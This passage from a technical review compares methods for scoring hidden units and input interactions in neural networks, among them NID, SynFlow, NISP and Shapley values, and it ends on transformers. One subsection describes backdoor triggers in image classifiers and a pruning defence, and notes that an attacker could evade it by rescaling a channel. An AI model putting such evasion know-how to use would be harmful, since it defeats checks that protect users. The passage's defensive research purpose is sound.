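Many of the functions contain squares, absolute values or cosines. A signed path sum could do badly on these, since a ReLU network may represent |x₆ + x₇| with two paths that are active on different inputs and have opposite weight products, which cancel in the sum.

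Tsang and colleagues trained an ordinary network and one with small single-input networks added to its output. The added networks were meant to capture main effects, the effects of one input alone, because an ordinary network can mix a main effect with other inputs and produce a false interaction. The researchers compared NID with methods including two-way ANOVA, a classical significance test based on linear models, and Additive Groves, which fits sets of regression trees with and without the interaction in question. The AUC here is the probability that a truly interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one.

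| Function | ANOVA | Additive Groves | NID, ordinary network | NID, with single-input networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| F2 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F3 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F4 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| F5 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F6 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| F7 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| F8 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| F9 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
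| F10 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

NID's lead over Additive Groves comes almost entirely from F5 and F6. On the other eight functions, Additive Groves and NID with single-input networks both average 0.93, and NID on the ordinary network averages 0.91. NID has a clearer advantage in speed, running orders of magnitude faster because Additive Groves has to fit models for each interaction it tests.

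On F6, the single-input networks made the result worse. F6 contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), an interaction of three inputs. But when one of these inputs is close to 1 or −1, the expression is roughly a constant plus half the square of each input. The single-input networks learned these squared terms, which left little interaction for the main network to learn. NID gave pairs of these inputs low scores, which was correct for this network but counted as an error because the formula for F6 contains the interaction.

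NID also handled many inputs. Tsang and colleagues generated 10,000 data points with 1,000 inputs and 950 interacting pairs, and used a larger network with five hidden layers. The AUC was 0.984, but with 498,550 non-interacting pairs, this means that about 8,000 of them (1.6%) rank above a true pair on average. A few true pairs ranked very low could account for much of that average, but a researcher who wanted to find all 950 would have to check many false candidates.

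In a test with 200 inputs, yes-or-no outcomes and 73 interacting pairs, NID had an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.925 for FHIM, a method designed to find products of inputs.

### Where NID fails

NID did much worse against Shooter, a logistic regression method that searches for products of up to five inputs. Recall is the share of true interactions that a method finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are true.

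| Inputs in the interaction | Shooter, precision | Shooter, recall | NID, precision | NID, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 100% | 90% | 21% |
| 3 | 96% | 96% | 91% | 19% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 21% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 30% |

Shooter had the advantage of assuming that interactions are products, as all of them were in this test. But NID's low recall also reflects its design, because each set it proposes from a unit contains the previous one. The interactions NID reported were always subsets or supersets of one another, while the true interactions did not all follow this pattern. If x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ both depended on the same first-layer unit, the greedy search could propose only one of the two pairs from that unit.

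Overlapping pairs cause a related problem. In x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, every pair interacts but the three inputs do not interact as a group. NID often ranks the pairs perfectly when it considers only pairs, but it often reports {1,2,3} as a single interaction when it considers sets of any size. Tsang and colleagues do not know whether the search fails to separate the pairs or the network approximates them with a joint effect. Correlated inputs can also lead to false or missed interactions, as they can with other methods.

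On real data, nobody knows the true interactions, so the evidence is indirect. For California house prices, NID ranked longitude and latitude as the strongest pair, which makes sense because prices depend on location. A model with no interactions had a higher test error than the full network, and adding about two interactions closed 99% of that gap. This suggests that the interactions are useful for prediction, but not that NID's list is complete or correctly ordered.

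### An interaction that forms in the second layer

Because NID ignores interactions that form after the first hidden layer, it ranks the pairs in the example wrongly if the inputs can only be 0 or 1. With no negative weights or inputs, A, B and C never switch off for such inputs, so each is a linear function of them:

A = x₁ + 0.5x₂

B = x₂ + 0.8x₃

C = 0.2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

P is always on or exactly zero, so it is linear as well. The only bend is in Q:

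Q = ReLU(2A − B) = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.8x₃)

x₂ has dropped out, because it adds the same amount to 2A as it does to B. The only pair that can interact is therefore {1,3}. With x₂ at 0, the outputs are:

| x₁ | x₃ | P | Q | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Separately, x₁ adds 0.1 and x₃ adds 0.9, but together they add 1.8, so their interaction is 0.8. NID gives this pair its lowest score, 0.1, and gives scores of 2.1 and 1.7 to pairs that do not interact. The greedy search might not propose {1,3} at any unit, because only C connects to both inputs and all of C's weights are equal.

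If the inputs can also be negative, A and B do switch off, and all three pairs interact. With two inputs set to −1 or 1 and the third at 0, the interaction is 1.2 for {1,2}, 2.6 for {2,3} and 1.0 for {1,3}. NID's scores are the same in both cases because they depend only on the weights. The inputs in nearly all of the ten simulated data sets ranged from −1 to 1, which is the easier case for NID.

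Tsang and colleagues argue that the first layer is enough in practice because NID performed well in their tests. They leave common units in later layers to future work.

### A threshold instead of a product

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, replaced the product of weights with a threshold. Their method, Persistence Interaction Detection (PID), starts with an empty network and adds connections in decreasing order of absolute weight. A set of inputs becomes a candidate when all its members connect to a first-layer unit and that unit connects to the output. It stops being a separate candidate when another input joins. PID scores the set by squaring the gap between the thresholds at which these two events happen and adding the results over the units.

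PID divides all the weights by the largest, which is 2 in the example. At unit A, x₁ connects at a threshold of 0.5 and x₂ at 0.25. x₃ has a weight of zero and joins only when the threshold reaches 0, so {1,2} lasts from 0.25 to 0. At unit B, {2,3} lasts from 0.4 to 0. PID therefore ranks {2,3} above {1,2}, the opposite of NID's order, and gives {1,3} nothing. It also misses the interaction in Q, because Liu and colleagues apply it at the first layer, as Tsang and colleagues do with NID.

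A path's strength in PID depends on its weakest connection, so adding more paths or more weight elsewhere does not raise it. This avoids the rapid growth of z with depth, but PID's score does not bound the gradient. Unlike NID's score, it also changes under rescaling. Doubling A's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones makes {1,2} last from 0.5 to 0 and rank above {2,3}. Liu and colleagues prove that small changes to the weights cause only small changes in the score, but this does not prevent large changes under rescaling, which can change the weights by any amount.

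They tested both methods on the same trained networks, with essentially the same ten functions and the same layer sizes that Tsang and colleagues used. PID had an average AUC of 0.957 and NID had 0.951. The scores varied by 0.06 to 0.07, ten times the difference between the averages. Training made a much larger difference than the choice of method:

| Networks | NID | PID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks trained by Tsang and colleagues | 0.92 | not tested |
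| Networks trained by Liu and colleagues | 0.951 | 0.957 |
| The same, with ten times the L1 penalty | 0.876 | 0.885 |

With the stronger penalty, NID's AUC on F6 fell from 0.999 to 0.740. The weights showed that the network had learned separate effects for x₈, x₉ and x₁₀ instead of an interaction. Here too, the score was low partly because the network had not learned the formula.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the two methods performed so similarly because the later layers "played lesser roles in this specific setting". If they are right, the test provides little evidence about z, which is calculated entirely from the later layers.

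### Methods that use derivatives

Integrated Hessians extends integrated gradients to pairs of inputs. It divides the output among the inputs, then divides each input's share among the inputs again. The part of x₁'s share that depends on x₃ measures their interaction. The method explains one prediction at a time and accounts for interactions in every layer, not just the first. It requires second derivatives, but a ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so users replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation.

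Even so, it can miss an interaction that removal would find. In the example, take x₁ = x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 0, with a baseline of zero. P and Q are both on along the whole straight line from the baseline to this input, so the gradient is constant and the pair {1,3} gets a score of 0. With a close smooth approximation to the ReLU, the score is still near 0. Setting the inputs to zero one at a time and then together gives an interaction of 0.8, because setting only x₁ to zero turns Q off.

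Bayesian neural networks learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. A researcher can draw many networks from these distributions, calculate interactions from each one's second derivatives, and see how much the results vary. NID gives one number without a measure of its uncertainty, although training several networks can provide a rough estimate. The Bayesian approach takes more computation, and like Integrated Hessians it does not rely on z.

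### What the scores reveal about z

The most direct test of z would be to run NID without it, so that every first-layer unit counts equally. Neither Tsang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did this, so their results do not show how much z contributes.

In the example, leaving out z changes the score from 2.1 to 0.7 for {1,2}, from 1.7 to 1.0 for {2,3}, and from 0.1 to 0.2 for {1,3}. For inputs between −1 and 1, the new scores rank the pairs correctly by strength, while NID's scores with z do not. A's z is twice its largest gradient, so using z overstates the strength of the pair that A combines. The example shows that z can make a ranking worse, but it uses an invented network with three inputs, so it cannot show what happens in trained networks.

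The improvement would not change the AUC, which only measures whether true pairs rank above false ones, because all three pairs here are true. A useful experiment would therefore also compare the scores with the measured strength of each interaction. It would need networks trained with an L1 or L2 penalty, since rescaling a unit changes how much it contributes to a score that omits z.

The values of z may matter little for the AUC. Liu and colleagues examined a network trained on F3, in which x₉ and x₁₀ each affect the output but do not interact with any variable. Only a few first-layer units had large weights from either input. They conclude that networks tend to separate different interactions in the first layer. If training leaves no unit with large weights from both inputs of a false pair, that pair will get a low score for almost any values of z. To get a higher score, a true pair needs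 only one unit that has large weights from both inputs and a z that is not close to zero.

The z values for individual units can therefore have large errors even when the AUC is high. Each pair's score is also a sum over 140 units, so an overestimate at one unit can offset an underestimate at another. Testing z as a measure of a unit's influence would require knowing each unit's influence separately, which the formulas behind these data sets do not provide.

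## What happens when units are removed from trained networks

Removal experiments can measure the influence of each hidden unit separately. An experimenter scores the units of a trained network, removes some of them and measures the change in the output or the accuracy. If the score reflects influence, removing high-scoring units should change the output or accuracy much more than removing low-scoring ones.

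### What a removal experiment measures

The effect of removing a unit depends on what replaces its value. *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) uses the unit's mean over the training data and defines the unit's effect on an output as the root mean square of the resulting change. In a ReLU network, the limit on removal implies that this effect is at most z times the standard deviation of the unit's value.

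If a unit always outputs 5, replacing its output with the mean changes nothing, but replacing it with zero might ruin the network. An engineer could delete this unit without changing the network's output by adding its constant contribution to the next layer's biases. Mean replacement is therefore a better test of whether the network needs the unit, since zero replacement also measures the effect of losing the constant.

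Removing units one at a time can understate the influence of redundant units. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − u₁ − u₂) and both units have the value 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Each unit looks useless when tested alone, although z is 1 for both. Language models show a similar effect, called self-repair. Measuring accuracy can also understate influence, because accuracy changes only when a different class gets the highest output.

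Most pruning studies train the network further after removing units, a step called fine-tuning. The remaining units can then compensate for the missing ones, so a network pruned with a bad score may still recover most of its accuracy. The score is therefore better judged by accuracy before fine-tuning, although accuracy afterward shows whether the smaller network is useful. In either case, pruning by the score should at least preserve more accuracy than removing the same number of units at random.

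### Importance passed back from the last layer

Yu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *NISP*, used almost the same formula as z to prune image classifiers. Their method, Neuron Importance Score Propagation, tries to preserve the values in the final response layer, the one that feeds the classification step. Each unit j in this layer has a non-negative importance s_j. If pruning changes the unit's value by Δ_j on some example, the error on that example is

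Σ_j s_j |Δ_j|

Yu and colleagues try to choose a fixed number of units to keep in an earlier layer k so that the total error over the data is as small as possible. Finding the best set exactly is hard, so they minimise an upper bound on the error.

They start from the argument that also proves the bound on z. For a 1-Lipschitz activation function, it gives this limit on the change in the final response layer, layer n:

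|Δh(n)| ≤ |W(n)| … |W(k+1)| |Δh(k)|

Setting a unit to zero changes it by |h_i|, and the units that stay in the layer do not change. Weighting the final changes by their importance therefore limits the error on one example to

Σ s_i(k) |h_i(k)|, over the removed units i

where

s(k) = |W(k+1)|ᵀ … |W(n)|ᵀ s(n)

The scores can be calculated one layer at a time, from the last to the first:

s(k) = |W(k+1)|ᵀ s(k+1)

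This is the recursion for z, and it would give z itself if the starting scores s(n) were the absolute output weights. Yu and colleagues instead get the starting scores from Inf-FS, an algorithm that needs data because it ranks the final responses by their variance and their correlations with one another. They also prune while moving backwards, and a pruned unit passes no importance to earlier layers.

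The ranking comes from summing the limit over all examples and replacing each unit's total size, Σ|h_i|, with a single constant at least as large as every total. The limit is then smallest when the units with the lowest s_i are removed. The replacement keeps the limit valid but brings back the rescaling problem, because rescaling changes s_i but not s_i|h_i|.

In the example network, the best unit to keep depends on the objective. With starting scores of 1 for P and Q, the method scores A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0.5, so it keeps A if only one unit can stay. At A = B = C = 1, this changes P from 3.5 to 2 and Q from 1 to 2, an error of 2.5. Keeping only B would change P to 1 and Q to 0, an error of 3.5. A is therefore the right choice for the error that Yu and colleagues set out to limit. But the output, P − Q, falls from 2.5 to 0 with A alone and only to 1 with B alone. Their error sums the absolute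 changes in P and Q, so it doesn't reflect how the last step combines them.

Yu and colleagues experimented on convolutional networks, in which a filter applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image and the results form a channel. They scored each channel by summing its units' scores, removed whole channels, and compared the fine-tuned networks with those from other pruning and compression methods. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs.

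| Network and data | Accuracy lost, NISP | Computation saved, NISP | Accuracy lost, rival | Computation saved, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 1.43 points | 68% | 2.00 points | 50% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.21 points | 58% | 0.24 points | 52% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 points | 44% | −0.02 points | 28% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.89 points | 44% | 0.84 points | 37% |

The comparison method differs from row to row. These were good results for 2017, but they provide little evidence about the scores because the networks were fine-tuned after pruning and before measurement.

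Comparisons that changed only one part of the method are more useful. Yu and colleagues replaced the Inf-FS starting scores with the sum of each final unit's absolute incoming weights. The modified method lost much more accuracy on AlexNet and a small CIFAR-10 network, although it still beat random pruning and training a network of the same reduced size from scratch. So a good part of the original method's success came from starting scores that used data.

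Yu and colleagues tested NISP's backward pass by comparing it with ranking each layer's units separately using Inf-FS. Separate ranking did worse on the small CIFAR-10 network. Before fine-tuning, its error in the final responses also rose steeply with depth, and NISP's error was lower in every case. This is the best evidence here for multiplying absolute weights backwards, though the measured error is close to the one NISP is designed to limit. They did not start from the output weights, so they did not test z itself. They also did not compare each unit's score with the effect of removing that unit.

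### SynFlow and the emptied layer

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, applied absolute path products to single weights. Their algorithm, SynFlow, removes weights before training starts. It scores the weight from unit j to unit i of the next layer by

z_i × |W_ij| × u_j

Here u_j is the sum of the absolute path products from the inputs to unit j. If the network has several outputs, z_i includes the paths to all of them. The score is therefore the total strength of the paths that run through the weight. The scores of a unit's incoming weights add up to z_i × u_i, which is the scale-independent bound z × p without the biases. Rescaling a unit doesn't change any of these scores.

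In a layered network, every path crosses each layer exactly once, so the scores add up to the same total in every layer. In the example with inputs x₁ and x₂, the products z × u are 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and 4 and 3 for P and Q, so both layers total 7.

This equality can lead an algorithm to remove every weight between two layers if it ranks the weights of all layers together. In the network with layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units, 14,000 weights connect the first two hidden layers and 20 weights lead to the output. Both groups have the same total score, so the output weights score 700 times higher on average. If all the weights in a layer had equal scores, removing the 14,000 lowest-scoring weights at once would delete every connection between the first two hidden layers. The inputs could no longer affect the output, and training could not repair the network. Tanaka and colleagues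 call this layer-collapse.

SynFlow avoids emptying a whole layer by removing a few weights, recalculating the scores and repeating. Every layer has the same total score, so when a layer loses weights, the scores of its remaining weights rise relative to those in other layers. Tanaka and colleagues prove that if each round removes less than one layer's total score whenever possible, no layer empties while there are still other weights to remove. They use 100 rounds, so to keep one weight in 1,000, they remove about 6.7% of the remaining weights each round.

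SynFlow was compared with random pruning, pruning by weight size, and two methods that use gradients of the training loss, SNIP and GraSP. Across 12 combinations of network and image data set, SynFlow gave the highest accuracy after training whenever fewer than about one weight in 32 remained. When more weights remained, it was competitive, but SNIP or GraSP sometimes did better. SynFlow needs 100 passes through the network and no data, while SNIP and GraSP need 10,000 passes on ImageNet. Repeating SNIP in rounds postponed layer-collapse but did not prevent it.

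The experiments show which sparse networks train well, and much of SynFlow's lead at extreme compression comes from keeping the network connected. The experiments do not show that path products identify the influential units of a trained network, because SynFlow scored the weights while they were still random. The analysis of layer-collapse does apply to units, though. Ranking all hidden units by z × u in one list would tend to empty the widest layers first. Yu and colleagues avoided this by fixing the share of units to remove in each layer.

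### Weights before the unit as a defence against backdoors

An attacker can train an image classifier to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a small pattern, the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Such a backdoor is hard to notice, and a user who downloads the network may have no data with which to look for it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that a channel that detects the trigger must respond strongly to a small change in the image. They prune the channels with an unusually high limit on that response:

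‖w_k‖ × σ(W(ℓ−1)) × … × σ(W(1))

Here w_k holds the incoming weights of channel k in layer ℓ, and σ is a matrix's largest singular value. The product of singular values is the same for all channels in a layer, so their scores differ only because of their incoming weights. The method removes channels whose score is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average. For convolutions, Zheng and colleagues approximate the singular values by reshaping the weights into a smaller matrix, so the values they calculate are not guaranteed bounds.

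This limit concerns how much the image can change the channel, so a channel with no connection to the output could still have a high score. By contrast, z concerns how much the unit can change the output.

The pruning nevertheless worked well in tests by Zheng and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9%. The procedure took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor. They also measured how much the trigger changed each channel in one attacked network, and found that the channels that changed most usually had high scores.

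A rival method, adversarial neuron pruning, disturbs the units and measures how the output responds, so its approach is closer to z. It needs clean images, of which it had 500 for CIFAR-10, and it left an average attack success rate of 18.2%. Most of that figure comes from one attack on which it failed. Without that attack, its average would be 6.9%, compared with 3.1% for the weight-based method. However, for three of the seven attacks, the published results for adversarial neuron pruning are identical to those of another defence to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

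A threshold u between 3 and 4 worked in most cases, but the best value for one architecture was about 9. An attacker who knows about the defence could evade it by rescaling a ReLU channel, which would lower the channel's score without affecting the backdoor.

*Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, criticises the method for ignoring data, since data can reveal how a backdoor behaves. *BackdoorBench* (2024) warns that researchers have tested attacks and defences under such different settings that many comparisons are unfair or misleading. This is a reason for caution about the low success rates that Zheng and colleagues report from their own experiments.

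### Scores that use data

Many researchers measure a hidden unit's importance by its value, or by its value times its gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that both can mislead. A ReLU unit's value is never negative, even if the unit lowers the output. Multiplying by the gradient accounts for the direction of the effect, but the product can still have the wrong sign, be far too large, or be too small. In the earlier example where the output is ReLU(h − 1), the product at h = 1.1 is 1.1, although the output is only 0.1. (Their own example puts the input just below 1, where the gradient is zero and the problem does not arise.) In the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − h), the product at h = 2 is zero, although the output is 1.

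Conductance, an alternative measure, follows the network as its input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. It multiplies the unit's change at each small step by the gradient of the output with respect to the unit, then sums the products. This gives 0.1 for ReLU(h − 1) and 1 for 1 − ReLU(1 − h), the same as the effects of removing the unit. The conductances in a layer add up to the total change in the output.

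When a layer has several units, conductance and removal can give different results. In the example network, let x₁ and x₂ rise together from 0 to 1. P and Q stay on throughout, so A's gradient and conductance are both zero. Removing A when both inputs reach 1 still lowers the output by 1. A's Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders in which units can be added, includes half of its interaction with B.

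| Measure at x₁ = x₂ = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Value times gradient | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Conductance | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Removal effect | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All the measures that use the input put B first, and z puts A first.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores with removal effects in an image classifier and a classifier of positive and negative reviews. They removed one filter at a time by setting its bias to minus infinity, which keeps a ReLU off, and recorded the change in the classifier's score. They used 100 inputs for each network. The average correlations were:

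| Measure | Image classifier | Review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Value times gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Average gradient along the line | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Value | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues call the high figures for value times gradient partly an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like calculating a gradient. The objection is fair if the aim is to divide a prediction among the units. But value times gradient is the better measure for predicting the effect of removing a single unit, and it takes less computation.

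The average gradient predicted removal effects poorly, which suggests that z may too. Neither measure includes how much the unit itself changes, since z limits the gradient and not the unit's value. However, the figures for the average gradient do not apply directly to z, because the negative correlation in the review classifier comes from signs, and z has none.

Removing several filters gave conductance better support. When filters were chosen by conductance, removing an average of 3.7 of the image classifier's 5,484 was enough to change its answer. Removing the top 10 by average gradient changed the answer for only 5 of the 100 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues also selected filters to train simple classifiers for sets of five ImageNet labels. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance, 57% for value times gradient and 47% for value alone. With 20 filters, the first two were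 closer, at 88% and 84%. This second experiment tests whether a filter's value helps to identify a class, not whether the original network relies on the filter.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier. They removed the filters one by one in a random order, recorded how much accuracy fell with each removal, and averaged these drops over many orders. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean, and did not retrain the network.

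Two shortcuts made this feasible, each cutting the computation by about a factor of ten. The first was to stop measuring once so many filters were gone that the network no longer worked. The second was to stop sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100.

When Ghorbani and Zou removed the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values, accuracy fell from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. When they ranked filters by conductance instead, they had to remove about twice as many to bring accuracy down to chance. They also looked for filters that mattered for one class, such as zebras or police vans. They found these more effectively with Shapley values than by measuring the size of a filter's weights or response, or the effect of removing it alone.

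Shapley values have an advantage in this comparison because they are themselves averages of removal effects. Ghorbani and Zou used separate images for scoring and testing, so the advantage does not come from overfitting to the scoring images. The comparison with weight size comes closest here to testing a weight-only score in a large network, but it used the norm of a filter's own weights, which leaves out the later layers.

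Some filters reduce accuracy, but z cannot be used to identify them because it is never negative. In a network that detected gender from faces, removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. A filter's importance also depends on which behaviour is measured. Ghorbani and Zou calculated separate values for how much each filter of Inception-v3 helped an attacker who slightly distorted images. The resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy. An engineer can calculate z for different outputs, but distorted and ordinary images affect the same outputs, so z would give the same ranking for both.

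### Shapley values against the size of the weights

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, compared the size of each unit's weights with its influence. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 5 to 200 units to classify the MNIST handwritten digits. They used an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or neither, and trained ten networks for each setting. All the settings gave more than 90% accuracy. They then estimated each unit's Shapley value for accuracy, setting the outputs of removed units to zero, and correlated it with the mean of the unit's absolute incoming and outgoing weights.

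Without a penalty, the correlation was close to zero in networks of up to about 50 units, roughly the number the task needs, and rose in larger networks. With a penalty, especially L1, it was high at every size. Dixit and colleagues suggest that in a small network without a penalty, every unit contributes and its influence is spread over many weights. Larger networks have more units than they need, so a few can become dominant and develop larger weights. A penalty strengthens this pattern by shrinking the weights of unneeded units.

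They checked the Shapley values by removing units from the networks with 200:

| Units removed | With L1 or L2 penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with the highest Shapley values | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy falls to 50% |
| 160 with the lowest Shapley values | No effect | Slight fall |

With a penalty, only 40 of the 200 units contributed to the output, which makes the high correlation less impressive. Suppose 160 units have weights and Shapley values near zero, and among the other 40 the two quantities vary independently, with a standard deviation of half their mean. The correlation over all 200 units would still be about 0.76. The weights would identify the idle units but would be useless for ranking the other 40.

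The mean absolute weight is also very different from z. MNIST images have 784 pixels and there are ten digits, so if the mean includes all of a unit's weights equally, 784 of the 794 are incoming. A unit whose outgoing weights were all zero could have a high mean, although its z would be zero for every output. Rescaling a ReLU unit also changes its mean weight but not its Shapley value. Therefore, neither the near-zero correlation in the smaller networks nor the high correlation under L1 shows whether z would work in those networks.

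With one hidden layer, z for each digit is the absolute value of one output weight. The experiment therefore could not have tested products of weights over several layers, where cancellation and inactive units make z a looser bound. A better test would use deeper networks and compare the effect of removing a unit with z, z times the spread of the unit's value, and the unit's value times its gradient. It would report the correlations separately for units that are not idle. Tsang and colleagues trained their networks with an L1 penalty, so the penalised networks would be the relevant ones for their method.

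Dixit and colleagues also applied Shapley values to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight subnetworks called experts, and the model uses two of them for each piece of text. Estimating the values of all 256 experts from 1,000 random orders took almost nine days on one graphics processor. The tasks were arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities, and one expert in an early layer was important for all three. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven in its layer made no significant difference.

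Dixit and colleagues then removed experts according to their Shapley values for arithmetic and tested the model on GSM8K, school mathematics problems on which it normally scores about 65%. Removing the lowest-ranked expert raised accuracy slightly. Removing the 70 lowest lowered it by 14%, about as much as removing one high-ranking expert, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The researchers warn that finding out whether two units do the same job would require measuring their interaction, which individual Shapley values do not capture. They did not compare the experts' Shapley values with their weights.

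## What carries over to large language models

Estimating the Shapley values of Mixtral's 256 experts took almost nine days, and each expert contains thousands of hidden units. A measure computed from the weights alone would be far faster. But the formula for the aggregated downstream weight z assumes a plain feedforward network, and language models differ from that design in several ways.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream and adds its result back. Attention blocks move information between tokens. For each token, they score the tokens up to that point using dot products, turn the scores into positive shares that add up to 1 (softmax), and mix the tokens' information in those proportions. Multilayer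 perceptron (MLP) blocks work on one token at a time and contain the hidden units. Each unit has input weights, which read from the stream, and output weights, which write to it. Before each block, a normalisation step divides the stream by a measure of its size. After the last layer, another normalisation and a matrix called the unembedding give every possible next token a score, called its logit.

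### Where the product of weights breaks down

Skip connections are the easiest of these departures to handle, because adding an identity matrix to each block's factor accounts for them. But they make the bound grow quickly. In a model with 32 layers of two blocks each, a path can go through or around each of the 64 blocks, so there are 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) paths, with lengths from 0 to 64 blocks. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that a skip connection can double the bound at every block even if the block's own Lipschitz constant is only 1.

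Attention is a more serious problem, because its Lipschitz constant is infinite. Take three tokens with one number each, v, −v and 0, and set all the attention weights to 1. The last token's score for each token is the product of their two numbers. All three scores are 0, so the token attends to all three equally and its output is their average, 0. If its number rises slightly, its attention shifts towards v and away from −v, and its output rises at the rate

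1/3 + 2v²/3

The rate is 1 for v = 1, 67 for v = 10 and 6,667 for v = 100. The weights are the same in all three cases, so no number computed from weights alone can bound it. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves the general result and traces it to the same cause, which is that when one token's values are zero, its gradient grows with the variance of the other tokens.

According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, though the known bounds on that constant grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. Normalisation helps by limiting the size of the inputs.

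But normalisation also makes a unit's influence harder to bound, because it divides by a quantity that depends on the input. Software usually adds a small constant, such as 0.00001, to the mean square before taking the root. With that constant, the slope near zero can reach 1/√0.00001, or about 316. Without it, the slope has no limit. When the stream is large, each unit's contribution shrinks as the rest of the stream grows. In many models, the stream's size grows exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues observed this in their 18-layer research model (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). An early unit and a late unit with identical output weights can therefore have very different effects on the final scores.

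Many current models also use a different kind of hidden unit, whose value is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through an activation function. The unit's slope with respect to either sum depends on the other sum, so it has no fixed maximum, whereas a ReLU's slope is at most 1.

### Transformers trained to have a bound

Newhouse and colleagues changed the architecture so that a finite bound existed. They removed all normalisation, rescaled the attention scores, and divided the GELU activation by 1.1289, its steepest slope. They also replaced each skip connection with a weighted average of the stream and the block's output. After every training step, they capped the norm of each weight matrix, which limits how much the matrix can enlarge a typical entry of its input. To calculate the bound, they first bounded the stream's size at each layer, then combined the blocks'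 constants.

For small models, this worked well. A transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, had a bound below 2 and predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Its error was lower than that of a published baseline, although the researchers note that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully. The results for models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, were very different:

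| Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| None, with ordinary architecture | Infinite | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10 had about half the accuracy of the ordinary one. To match the ordinary model, Newhouse and colleagues needed four times as much training text and a bound of 10^264. Under that bound, an input change of 10^−100 could change the output by 10^164, so the bound doesn't rule out anything that could happen in practice.

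The largest activations suggest that the model operates far from this worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160 in the model with the enormous bound, while the largest in the ordinary model was 148,480. Newhouse and colleagues think their bounds may be loose and leave tighter methods to future work. The caps still helped in practice, since the modified architecture trained stably with them and failed without them.

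These bounds apply to whole models rather than single units. A bound that was equally loose for every unit could still rank the units correctly, but equal looseness is unlikely in a transformer. Attention and normalisation scale different units' effects by different amounts, and those amounts change with the prompt. Researchers looking for important units in language models therefore mostly use scores computed for particular prompts.

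### Activation times output weights

The simplest of these scores follows each path for only one step. A unit with value h and output weights w adds the vector hw to the stream, and the unit's score is the length of this vector, which is |h| times the length of w. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, used this score to look for units that help a model refuse harmful requests.

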